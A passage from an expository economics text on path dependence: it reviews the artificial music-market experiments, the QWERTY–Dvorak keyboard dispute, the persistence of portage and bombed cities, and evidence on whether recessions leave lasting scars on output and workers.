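The gambling experiments show how people respond to a process the researchers have fixed. In a market, people's choices can also change the process, as in the urn models, where early success makes later success more likely. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* with 14,341 website visitors, mostly recruited through a site popular with American teenagers.

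Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. The website randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers used a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality, meaning its appeal to visitors who could not see what others had chosen.

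The experiment ran twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first run, the website showed the songs in a grid, in random order for each visitor. In the second, it listed them in a single column, and visitors to the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The popularity of individual songs also varied between worlds. Some variation was bound to arise by chance, because the average song had only about 17 downloads per world in the first run. To account for this, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured how much a song's share of downloads differed between the halves. The shares differed significantly more between worlds than between halves, and the differences between worlds were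 larger in the second run, when popular songs appeared at the top.

Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Rankings varied most for songs of middling quality. Market shares varied most for the best songs, because a good song could stay near the top in every world while its lead changed a great deal. Better songs were more successful on average, so the independent group's preferences were useful for predicting the average result across worlds, but much less useful for predicting which middling song would become a hit in a particular world.

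The second run does not isolate the effect of seeing download counts, since it also moved popular songs to a more prominent position. Its participants were also 74 percent female, compared with 36 percent in the first run. The comparison within each run is more reliable, because the website assigned visitors to groups at random. Later work suggests that how unpredictable a market is depends on how it is set up. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, reports an experiment in which social influence did not inherently lead to unpredictability.

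In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with 2,930 people who were generally older than the original participants and had different musical preferences. The effects on individual choices and on the market as a whole were similar. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to teenagers, although two of the three original researchers ran the replication.

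In another experiment, with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity figures so that unpopular songs appeared popular. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports that the false popularity of most songs became real over time, but that this did not happen for the market as a whole. False information could therefore have a lasting effect on a song without completely replacing people's own preferences.

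None of these experiments can show that the differences between worlds would last forever. In the original study, the measures of inequality and unpredictability had become fairly stable by the end, so Salganik and colleagues thought more visitors would probably not have changed the results much. But 700 visitors per world were too few to detect a very slow return to a common ranking.

### What choices reveal about an economy

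People's choices do not show whether their economy is non-ergodic. In the gambling experiments, the researchers set the rules for how wealth changed. Apart from the limits on very high and very low totals, those rules made the level of wealth non-ergodic in both sessions, whatever the participants preferred. In the coin gamble, even growth-maximising stakes leave mean wealth well above median wealth.

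Conversely, everyone in an economy might try to maximise growth, as ergodicity economics predicts, while wages, taxes and public services pulled incomes back towards a common distribution. A person's income relative to the average could then be ergodic. A laboratory measure of $\eta$ would be the same in both economies, so researchers need to follow incomes and wealth over time to tell them apart. Meder and colleagues likewise do not claim that people maximise the growth of their real wealth outside the laboratory.

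The music experiments come closer to testing path dependence, because the same songs had different results when the market started again. But the researchers decided how prominently to display popularity, and visitors could not meet each other or read reviews. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and the media also affect success. In a real market, nobody can observe how else the market could have developed, so any claim that a different product could have won must rely on historical evidence.

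## Historical cases and natural experiments

Historians can study how one technology came to dominate and whether its rivals were better, though they cannot restart a market as the music experimenters did. The best-known example is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard.

### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Its typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result. If a bar stuck, every further keystroke printed the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage and noticed. Sholes rearranged the keys, which had been in alphabetical order, to make jams less frequent. The arms manufacturer Remington acquired the manufacturing rights in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

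At the start of the 1880s, the United States had at most about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and newer designs avoided jams in other ways. Some rivals used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

David attributed QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and, by his account, was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices wanted the keyboard typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the one offices already had, so each choice of QWERTY made the next more likely, as in Arthur's adoption model. Manufacturers could change their layouts cheaply but typists could not easily relearn theirs, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concluded that competition had led the industry to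 standardise on "the wrong system".

That conclusion requires evidence that a better system existed. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented an alternative layout in the 1930s. David cited Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to it gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

### Was the Dvorak keyboard better?

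In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was better than QWERTY. They eventually located the Navy's report on retraining typists and later described its flaws in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason. In the Navy's study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak for 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists received further training on QWERTY and gained 28 percent.

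But the report measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four. This raised the QWERTY group's measured starting speed and lowered its measured final speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the change to the starting speed alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was also the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak ran the experiment himself.

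In the 1950s, Strong tested the Dvorak keyboard for the General Services Administration, a federal agency. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on it as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. The groups were small, but this is good evidence against retraining experienced typists and weaker evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn.

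Ergonomic studies compare the layouts more directly. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) reports estimates from these studies that Dvorak is 2.3, 5 or 6.2 percent faster. Suppose the true figure is 5 percent and retraining takes 100 hours. A full-time typist would then need about 2,000 hours at the new speed, or roughly a year, to recover the lost time. Someone who types for one hour each working day would need about eight years. Most experienced typists would be right not to switch, even though a beginner might do slightly better with Dvorak. This could explain why few computer users have switched, although they can change the layout in software. Liebowitz and Margolis take the low rate of switching as evidence that Dvorak has no real advantage.

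David argued that employers did not pay for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. The strength of this explanation also depends on the size of the advantage. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would profit even from typists who left after a month, but if it took a year or more, the risk of losing them would be a much better reason not to pay.

Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that QWERTY's early rivals had a chance to compete. Frank McGurrin won a contest on a Remington in Cincinnati in July 1888, but in a New York contest a few weeks later, he typed 95.8 words a minute and May Orr typed 95.2. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. These results conflict with a popular version of the story, in which McGurrin was the world's only touch typist and his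 Cincinnati win settled the matter in QWERTY's favor.

This evidence counts against the claim that QWERTY was clearly inferior, but much less against path dependence. If the layouts were about equally good, a small early lead, even one due to chance, was more likely to decide which became the standard.

Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no cases of participants staying with an inferior product. However, people in a laboratory market can probably coordinate a switch more easily than typists and employers scattered across a country.

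In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) replied that economic theory gives no reason to expect the best technology to win when users benefit from each other's choices, so those who think QWERTY is the best available keyboard should have to prove it. He largely declined to argue about typing tests, and added that comparing today's keyboards would miss costs that people bore earlier, on older machines.

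The first point removes a presumption in QWERTY's favour without creating one against it. David claimed that the industry chose the wrong system, and the Navy study cannot support that claim. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that David's 1985 article entrenched misconceptions about the keyboard. The remaining evidence is consistent with lock-in, though probably at a small cost.

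### Three degrees of path dependence

The dispute is partly about what "path dependence" implies. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees and illustrate them with home video recorders, where the VHS format defeated Sony's Betamax:

| Degree | What happens | Video recorder example | Could someone have corrected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts but does no harm | The formats are equally good and VHS happens to win | There is nothing to correct |
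| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | Betamax later improves in ways that early buyers could not foresee | Not with what people knew at the time |
| Third | People end up with the worse option although a better one is known and feasible | Most buyers prefer Betamax, but each is unaware that the others do too | Yes |

Only third-degree path dependence implies a correctable error. In a second-degree case, a government with the same information as everyone else would have had no reason to choose differently. If QWERTY suited the machines of the 1870s and nobody foresaw touch typing, its adoption was at worst a case of second-degree path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis read David's claim as third-degree because, if retraining repaid its cost in ten days, typists and employers could still gain by switching.

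They expect third-degree cases to be rare, since anyone who knows of a better option can profit by organising a switch. The history of video recorders shows that an early lead need not be decisive. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, and RCA began selling VHS machines in the United States in the summer of 1977. VHS could record for longer, and it was outselling Betamax within months. However, both formats had wealthy corporate sponsors, and a standard that nobody owns may be harder to displace.

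David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objects that this definition makes serious lock-in almost impossible. If everyone would gain after paying the costs of switching, it is hard to see why rational people would not already have switched. The definition can also leave out a loss. Suppose another keyboard would have saved each typist 60 hours over a career, but relearning takes 100 hours. Typists are now right to stay with the old keyboard, but each is 60 hours worse off than if the industry had started with the other one. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this a third-degree error only if someone could have recognised the better keyboard in time.

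David is right to argue in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. A choice between two equally good standards can be as hard to forecast as one that leads to an inefficient outcome, and it still matters a great deal to the firms and workers on the losing side.

### Towns that outlived their purpose

Cities provide more cases for studying path dependence than the single contest between typewriter keyboards, and some have lost the advantage that first attracted people to them. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied American portages, where rapids or falls forced traders to carry boats or goods overland. Many lie on the fall line, where rivers in the south-east drop from the Piedmont to the coastal plain. Richmond, Virginia, grew where boats carrying tobacco from inland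 met ocean-going ships that could sail no further up the James River.

Canals, locks and railways made these stops unnecessary during the nineteenth century. The average fall-line county's share of the water-transport jobs along its river fell from 13.1 percent in 1880 to 2.6 percent in 1930.

Bleakley and Lin compared places within 15 miles of a point where a river crosses the fall line with other places in the same river basin. They included every such crossing, whether or not they knew of an early trading town there, so that failed towns did not drop out of the data. In simplified form, they estimated

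$$\ln d_i=\beta P_i+\text{controls}+\varepsilon_i$$

where $d_i$ is population density in 2000 and $P_i$ is 1 near a portage and 0 elsewhere. The controls include latitude, longitude and whether a place is near a river or the fall line. For small census areas, $\beta$ was 1.11. Since this is a difference in logarithms, density near a portage was about $e^{1.11}$, or three times, what it would otherwise have been. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1.6 to 5.9 times. With county data the estimate was about 2.5 times.

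They then tested whether the effect was larger where there had been more trade to attract. A river that drains a larger area above the falls would have brought more goods downstream. Density near the portage was about 4 percent higher for every 10 percent increase in that area, and the portage effect almost disappeared for the smallest river basins. Augusta, Georgia, has a large drainage area upstream, while Louisville, Georgia, has a small one. Augusta is about ten times the size of Louisville, even though Louisville was briefly the state capital.

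The old portage towns did not shrink relative to other places after portage became obsolete. Surviving buildings do not seem to be the reason, because only a small fraction of today's housing dates from before then, and that fraction is smaller near portages than elsewhere in the sample. Bleakley and Lin suggest that people and firms want to be near each other, and that the old towns gave them an obvious place to gather. They could not rule out the influence of some other durable asset they had not measured.

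The locations of these cities are path dependent, but chance played little part in them. Someone with a good map of the rivers could have predicted many of them. A forecaster in 1900 would have been wrong to assume that people would gradually leave places whose natural advantages no longer mattered.

### Cities that recovered from destruction

Japan's wartime cities suffered the opposite kind of shock, because Allied bombing destroyed what people had built but left the geography unchanged. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein used the bombing to test whether a temporary shock permanently changes a city's relative size.

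Suppose a city loses 30 percent of its population while other cities lose none. If relative city sizes follow a random walk, the city should then grow at the same rate as the others and remain 30 percent below its old path. To regain its former position, it would have to grow by about 43 percent relative to the others. Davis and Weinstein found that long-run city size was robust even to large temporary shocks. Bleakley and Lin describe the return to pre-war population trends as quick, so a forecast of a return to trend would have worked well.

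Davis and Weinstein concluded that geography determines which regions are densely populated, and that the benefits of being near other people and firms help determine how large the differences in density become. Their follow-up study, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), examined 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries and found no support for more than one stable pattern.

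However, a recovery does not prove that only one pattern was possible. Even severe bombing may not have pushed Japanese cities past the boundary between two stable states, just as the smaller burst of layoffs did not in the earlier unemployment example.

Hiroshima gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* uses data on individual city blocks and finds that the destroyed centre was again the main economic hub within five years of the atomic bombing. The site's observable advantages do not explain this. In a presentation, Yamagishi (2023) attributed the recovery to strong benefits from clustering and to people's expectation that the centre would recover. If people rebuilt there because they expected others to do the same, the city's history still determined the centre's location, even though most of the old buildings were gone.

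Some damaged cities did not recover their former position. The cities hit hardest by the 1906 San Francisco earthquake grew more slowly than less affected cities and showed no sign of catching up more than half a century later. When the earthquake struck, the American West was still attracting large numbers of migrants, who could settle elsewhere.

### An airport hub and Roman towns

A longer disruption gives people time to build a replacement. Berlin had Germany's leading airport before the Second World War, but the main hub moved to Frankfurt after the country was divided and stayed there after reunification in 1990. Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf studied this move in a 2011 paper, which Bleakley and Lin cite as evidence that history affects where air hubs are located.

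Airlines prefer a hub where passengers can connect to many other flights, and they invest heavily in facilities there. To bring the hub back to Berlin, many of them would have had to move at about the same time. But population and business had also shifted within Germany, so Frankfurt's remaining the hub does not by itself prove that the two cities were equally suitable. A researcher has to separate the effect of the existing hub from any new advantage of Frankfurt's location.

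Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch compared Roman towns in Britain and France. Urban life collapsed more completely in Britain after the fall of the Western Roman Empire. When towns revived, those in France tended to be at or near Roman sites, while those in Britain more often grew up in new places with better access to navigable water. The Romans had placed many towns to suit their roads, but water transport later became more important. The deeper collapse therefore gave Britain a chance to abandon outdated town locations.

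The size of a shock is only part of the explanation. The destruction of central Hiroshima was far more violent than the division of Germany, yet the city centre recovered and Berlin's air hub did not. In Hiroshima, people still knew where the centre had been, and no replacement had time to develop. Frankfurt had more than four decades to attract airlines and passengers. In Roman Britain, the institutions that might have sustained the old towns had largely disappeared.

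Geography also limits how much the location of economic activity can change. Bleakley and Lin suggest that natural advantages vary more across Japan than across the relatively flat American regions they studied. People are likely to return to good sites for cities if there are only a few, but where many sites would do, an old town can keep its position simply because it is already there. The average recovery rate of Japan's bombed cities would therefore be a poor guide to what will happen to an air hub.

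### Persistence or spatial noise?

The portage study belongs to a large literature on whether distant history still affects differences between places. A typical persistence regression tests whether places with some historical characteristic are richer or more populous today than places without it. But neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, so a thousand districts may provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations.

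Suppose 1,000 districts form 20 regions of 50, and all districts in a region share the same history. Let $m$ be the number of districts in a region and $\rho$ the correlation between the unexplained parts of any two districts' outcomes within it. A calculation that treats all districts as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $m=50$ and $\rho=0.5$, the factor is about 5. An estimate that appears to be five standard errors from zero is only about one standard error away, which is no evidence of an effect.

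The economic historian Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that this problem affects many well-known persistence studies. Kelly replaced their historical variables with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map, and the noise often predicted modern outcomes as well as the real variables did. High statistical significance is therefore weak evidence that history had an effect in those places, though Kelly's result does not rule one out.

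Researchers can respond by allowing for correlation between neighbours and by testing predictions that a smooth regional pattern is unlikely to produce. Bleakley and Lin did both, years before Kelly's criticism. They grouped more than 21,000 census areas into 53 river basins to calculate standard errors. Grouping by state or grid square, or allowing for correlation within a fixed radius, led to broadly similar conclusions. They also tested false portage sites further inland on major rivers, where the estimated effects were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

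The portage result is less certain than the number of census areas suggests. When Bleakley and Lin included only rivers that flow into the Atlantic, they had 22 basins, and the estimate of $\beta$ fell from 1.11 to 0.84, only about twice its standard error. The county estimate remained strong. The best evidence is that cities tend to appear where rivers cross the fall line, rather than elsewhere along it, and are larger where more trade would have come downstream. A study that finds only higher incomes across one broad region can't be checked this way.

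### Would another history have ended elsewhere?

A case study can show how an outcome came about and whether there were real alternatives. In his 1999 reply, David set out two requirements for establishing path dependence. There must have been several feasible paths, each stable enough that people would not soon have returned to a common one. The choice between them must also have been unintended, or made for reasons unrelated to the later consequences being studied. QWERTY plausibly meets both requirements, since rival keyboards were on sale and its designers were trying to prevent jams, not to create a standard for touch typists. But we cannot tell from one history how often QWERTY would win if the contest started again.

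Unlike a single case, a natural experiment provides a comparison. If a temporary shock permanently changes an outcome in the places it hits, while similar places that escaped it continue as before, more than one long-run outcome was possible. A recovery is less informative, because a larger or longer shock might have had a lasting effect. The recovery of Japanese cities therefore supports forecasts of recovery after similar destruction, but not the claim that cities always return to their old positions.

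A persistence regression can show that an old advantage still predicts where people live. It shows that other towns could have taken the place of today's cities only if we also assume that the comparison sites were equally suitable. Even a century of persistence doesn't rule out a very slow return to another pattern. If the extra density near portages had shrunk by 2 percent a year, only about 13 percent of it would remain after 100 years, and Bleakley and Lin would have seen a large decline. If it had shrunk by 0.1 percent a year, more than 90 percent would remain, and they could easily have missed the change.

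## Output, unemployment and workers after recessions

Recessions are far more common than competitions between keyboard layouts, so researchers can compare many of them and see how often economies return to their pre-recession path. An economy can start growing again, and even regain its old level of output, without returning to that path, because the path would have kept rising in the meantime.

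### What unit-root tests can decide

Economists once treated most recessions as temporary departures from a steady trend. In *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (1982), Nelson and Plosser tested that view on 14 long American series. For every series except unemployment, they could not reject a unit root, which would mean that the effects of shocks never fully fade. In western Europe, by contrast, unemployment stayed high for so long that Blanchard and Summers turned to hysteresis to explain it, although unemployment did eventually fall.

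Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, re-examined the same evidence and showed that the tests could not distinguish between models in which shocks have very different persistence. Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior beliefs, did not settle the question either. Cerra and colleagues report that 11 of the 14 series appeared to return to trend under one choice of prior, while seven appeared to have unit roots under another.

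A more informative approach is to measure how much of the movement in output lasts. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of output, and compare how much it varies over $k$ years with how much it varies over one:

$$V_k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y_{t+k}-y_t)}{k\,\operatorname{Var}(y_{t+1}-y_t)}$$

For a random walk, this ratio is 1 at every horizon. For a series that returns to a fixed trend, it approaches zero as $k$ grows, because later recoveries cancel earlier falls. John Cochrane estimated a ratio of about one third for the United States over long horizons. Timothy Cogley repeated the exercise for nine rich countries with data from 1871 to 1985 and found an average of 1.16. A forecaster who relied only on US data would therefore have overestimated recovery elsewhere.

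None of these methods identifies the cause of a lasting change. Teulings and Zubanov (2010), in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, recount a dispute from March 2009, when the White House's Council of Economic Advisers predicted a recovery on the grounds that "recessions are followed by rebound." The economist Greg Mankiw, who had co-written research showing little return to trend in output, was sceptical. Paul Krugman objected that this research mixed up slow growth caused by weak productivity with slow growth caused by a severe recession. Krugman was right, because if technology advances unevenly, output will have a unit root even if the economy recovers fully from every recession. To find out whether recessions do lasting damage, researchers have to look at what happens after recessions.

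### Output after financial crises

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, estimated how growth responds to financial and political crises in a large set of countries, then used the estimates to project the level of output. In simplified form, their model is

$$g_t=a+b\,g_{t-1}+c\,D_t$$

where $g_t$ is growth in year $t$ and $D_t$ is 1 when a crisis begins and 0 otherwise. Suppose $c$ is −4 percentage points and $b$ is 0.3. Growth is then 4 points lower in the year of the crisis, 1.2 points lower the next year and 0.36 points lower the year after. These losses add up to $c/(1-b)$, which leaves output about 5.7 percent below its old path.

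In data for 190 countries, the lasting loss of output averaged about 5 percent after a balance-of-payments crisis (when a country runs short of foreign currency), 10 percent after a banking crisis and 15 percent when both happened together. Cerra and Saxena found a partial rebound after civil wars but no significant rebound after financial crises. A coding error affected their civil war figures, and a 2012 correction by Mueller puts the average loss at 18 percent of output, according to FORRT's *Growth Dynamics*, an entry in a database of replications.

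The method attracted criticism. In the simplified version above, output cannot recover when $b$ is positive, because a crisis only subtracts from growth. Adding more lags allows a rebound, but the model can easily miss one that starts late. It can also overstate how long the effects of a crisis last if they fade faster than those of other shocks. In an example from Teulings and Zubanov, the effect of a banking crisis disappears after one year, while 95 percent of any other shock carries over each year. An economist who fits a single rate of persistence to both could conclude that the effect of a crisis shrinks by only about a third a year.

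Their alternative is to estimate the loss at each horizon separately:

$$y_{t+k}=a_k+b_k\,y_t+c_k\,D_t+\text{error}$$

Here $c_k$ is the effect on output $k$ years after a crisis begins, so the estimates would show a rebound in the eighth year even if the early years gave no sign of one. They also allowed for further crises during those $k$ years, which would otherwise make the original crisis look less damaging. Using data for 99 countries from 1974 to 2001, they found that a banking crisis lowered output by up to 10 percent after five years, with little sign of recovery afterwards. The loss was 14 percent in Africa and 6 percent elsewhere, so the average describes neither group well.

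Cerra and colleagues cite work by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff on about 100 systemic banking crises, after which income per person took eight years on average to regain its earlier level. If income would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, it was then still about 15 percent below its old path. Laurence Ball found that after the global financial crisis of 2008, estimates of potential output in 23 countries were on average 8.4 percent below the path expected in 2007. However, estimates of potential output tend to follow actual output down, so some of this loss may reflect a long slump that the estimators took to be permanent.

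### Did the recessions cause the losses?

After a recession, output may follow a lower path because productivity growth has slowed, rather than because of the recession itself. Suppose firms learn that productivity will grow by 1 percent a year instead of 2. They cut investment at once, which causes a recession, and the slower productivity growth then takes output further and further below its old trend. John Fernald and colleagues argued that something similar happened in the United States, where productivity growth had slowed before the financial crisis.

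The estimate of the earlier trend may also be too high. Suppose an economy's true trend is growth of 2 percent a year, but a boom raises growth to 3 percent for four years. At the peak, output is about 4 percent above trend. If a forecaster projects the boom's growth rate forward from the peak, the projection will be about 9 percent above the true trend five years later. An economy that has returned exactly to its trend will then appear to have a shortfall of that size.

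Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015), in *Inflation and Activity*, tried to address both problems in a study of 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies. To avoid measuring the trend at the top of a boom, they started each projection two years before the recession, or earlier if credit had been growing unusually fast. They estimated the trend over four or ten years, reduced its slope by one standard deviation, and adjusted for the gradual slowdown in rich countries' growth since the 1960s. They then compared the trend with average output three to seven years after the recession ended.

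Output was below the adjusted trend in 69 percent of cases, and in about a third of all cases the gap was still widening. But even if every economy recovered fully, chance events afterward would leave roughly half of them below trend, or somewhat fewer after the downward adjustments. On a crude calculation, the figure would reach 69 percent if just under 40 percent of recessions did lasting damage. The result is good evidence that output often stays low after recessions, but it does not show that two recessions in three do lasting damage.

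To separate possible causes, Blanchard and colleagues grouped the recessions by what had set them off. The percentages below are averages over several ways of measuring the trend.

| Recessions associated with | Number | Output later below trend | Output later below trend in all other recessions | Gap still widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A financial crisis | 23 | 83% | 66% | 35% |
| A rise in oil prices | 18 | 90% | 65% | 76% |
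| A deliberate reduction in inflation | 28 | 63% | 70% | 20% |

Most of the oil-related recessions happened in the 1970s, when productivity growth was slowing in many rich countries, so they are poor evidence that recessions cause lasting damage. The recessions that central banks caused by raising interest rates sharply to reduce inflation, mostly in the 1980s, are more useful. Central banks had no obvious reason to raise rates just before productivity weakened, so if output stayed low afterwards, hysteresis is a natural explanation.

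The evidence from these 28 recessions suggests hysteresis but does not establish it, partly because the sample is small. Output was later below the four-year trend in 19 of them and below the ten-year trend in 16. If each economy had an even chance of ending up below trend, the probability of at least 19 doing so would be about 4 percent, and of at least 16, about 29 percent. Several of the recessions also happened in different countries at around the same time, so they provide less evidence than 28 independent cases would.

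Blanchard and colleagues concluded that hysteresis, bad news and lasting supply problems probably all played a part, partly because the later gaps were so large. Simple hysteresis should leave a gap no larger than the fall in output during the recession, but in 68 larger recessions the gap was typically between one and two times that fall. Part of the excess may be arithmetic, though. If an economy that normally grows by 3 percent a year shrinks by 3 percent instead, it ends the year about 6 percent below trend, already twice the measured fall.

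Cerra and Saxena found that growth forecasts were too optimistic before financial crises, which is evidence against the view that these crises were a reaction to bad news forecasters already had. A slowdown could still have begun without anyone noticing. In reply to Fernald, Cerra and colleagues argue that an American productivity slowdown cannot by itself explain what happened in so many other advanced economies after 2008.

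### Interest rates set abroad

A stronger test would use recessions caused by something outside the country. Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2020), in *The Long-Run Effects of Monetary Policy*, looked for these in countries with fixed exchange rates. When money can cross borders freely, a country that ties its currency to Germany's has to follow German interest rates fairly closely, even if different rates would suit its own economy better. The German central bank sets its rates to suit Germany.

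The researchers removed the part of each change in the leading country's interest rate that could be predicted from economic conditions there. They used the remainder to isolate changes in other countries' rates that were unrelated to those countries' prospects. They then followed output for 12 years after each change, estimating the effect at each horizon separately, much as Teulings and Zubanov had done for banking crises. The data covered 17 advanced economies from 1900 to 2015, excluding the world wars.

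After an unexpected rise of one percentage point in the interest rate, output was about 4 percent lower 12 years later, although the interest rate had returned to normal by the fourth year. Controlling for nine features of the domestic economy instead of three reduced the estimated loss. Hours worked recovered fairly well, but the capital stock and productivity did not. Furlanetto and colleagues instead found that lasting damage came mainly through employment, so how the damage occurs remains uncertain, even if the damage is real.

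Higher German interest rates also reduce German demand for other countries' exports, which could explain part of the estimated loss. When Jordà and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated loss was smaller but still sizable. They found similar results when they allowed for breaks in productivity growth, or left out any one country or any five-year period. When they extended three earlier studies of the United States and Britain to eight years, they again found persistent effects.

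The lasting effect appeared only after interest rates rose. Cuts had no clear long-run effect on output, although the estimates were imprecise. If Jordà and colleagues are right, a rise in interest rates followed by an equal cut leaves output lower than before, whereas in a simple unit-root series the two effects would cancel out.

This is the best evidence that a temporary fall in demand can reduce output for a decade or more. It doesn't show that the loss is permanent, because the estimates stop after 12 years. The 4 percent figure also can't be applied to each percentage point of the steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, because that rise was largely a response to inflation, and the estimate is for rate changes that were not responses to a country's own economic conditions.

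### Falling from a ceiling

Milton Friedman proposed a different picture of recessions in 1964. He compared output to a string stretched along the underside of a board and lightly glued to it, which is occasionally plucked downwards and later springs back. Output runs along a ceiling, drops in a recession and then returns to the ceiling. A deeper recession should therefore lead to a larger recovery, but the size of a recovery should not affect how deep the next recession is.

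In *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019) found that large rises in American unemployment were followed by falls of similar size, but the size of a fall did not predict the size of the next rise.

If the plucking model is right, it is reasonable to forecast a return to normal after a recession, but the historical mean is the wrong estimate of normal. Suppose unemployment is 4 percent in good times and recessions sometimes push it up to 8 percent, so it averages 5.5 percent. A forecaster who expects a return to the mean will predict that unemployment will stop falling at 5.5 percent, but it will keep falling to 4 percent.

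The evidence on output is more mixed. James Hamilton estimated that a typical American recession since the Second World War lowered output permanently by about 3 percent. Chang-Jin Kim, James Morley and Jeremy Piger then added a rapid "bounce-back" phase to the model and found that the permanent effect was small. But in other countries the bounce-back was very weak, so the permanent effects remained large. Cerra and colleagues conclude that the low persistence of recessions' effects on output is peculiar to the United States.

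A full recovery does not prove that an economy recovers by itself. American output stayed low for most of the 1930s and rebounded in the 1940s, but economists widely attribute the rebound to military spending. On this account, a second, favourable shock offset the first. A statistician who looked only at the level of output could easily mistake this for an automatic return to trend.

The plucking pattern in unemployment is also compatible with lasting damage to output, because the ceiling on output can fall. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose a labour force of 1,000 people includes 50 who are unemployed. If a recession causes 40 people to give up looking, the unemployment rate returns to 5 percent when 48 of the remaining 960 are unemployed, but only 912 people then have jobs, down from 950.

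### Workers left behind by the recovery

Something similar happened in the United States after 2009. Unemployment eventually fell to low levels, but the share of the population in work stayed clearly below its earlier trend. Danny Yagan (2019) compared local areas to estimate how much the recession contributed to this. For every extra percentage point that unemployment rose in an area between 2007 and 2009, the area's working-age employment rate later fell by more than 0.3 percentage points relative to other areas.

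Comparing areas removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as an ageing population. For the same reason, it cannot measure the total national effect. If the less damaged areas gained jobs at the expense of the others, for example, adding up the local losses would overstate the damage. Yagan thought the most likely explanations were that workers had lost skills and that demand for labour had stayed low in the places hit hardest.

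Masao Fukui, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found that a national trend partly explained why employment recovered more slowly after the last three recessions they studied. Women's employment was no longer catching up with men's as fast as it had in earlier decades, when this catching-up added to every recovery. A forecaster who used the average speed of past recoveries would have overestimated the speed of the later ones, even if recessions had done no lasting harm.

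The evidence on people who lose their jobs is more consistent. Cerra and colleagues cite many studies in which displaced workers earned less for years afterwards, especially if they lost their jobs in a recession. Average earnings can recover even if these workers' earnings do not. Suppose 100 workers earn $50,000 each, and a recession permanently cuts the pay of ten of them to $40,000. If the other 90 later receive raises of about 2.2 percent, average pay returns to $50,000, but one worker in ten still earns a fifth less than before.

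Young people who leave education during a recession also earn less than those who graduate in better times, and the gap lasts for a long time. Even a loss that eventually fades can add up to a lot of money. If a graduate starts on 10 percent less pay and the gap shrinks by a fifth each year, the gap is only about 1 percent after ten years, but by then the graduate has lost almost half a year's pay. An economy can return to its old path well before these workers stop losing money, and they can be back in work without recovering what they have already lost.

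Julie Hotchkiss and Robert Moore found that a very strong labour market could undo part of the damage earlier recessions did to workers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that losing a job does a fixed amount of lasting harm. It also means that how a group of graduates fares depends partly on whether the next few years bring a boom or another recession.

### The pandemic as a test

The recession of 2020 was unusually deep but had little to do with the financial system. According to the IMF's *Slow-Healing Scars* (2021), the drop in output was roughly triple that of the global financial crisis and took half as long. The IMF still expected less lasting damage, because governments and central banks had largely prevented a financial crisis. It predicted that world output in 2024 would be about 3 percent lower than expected before the pandemic.

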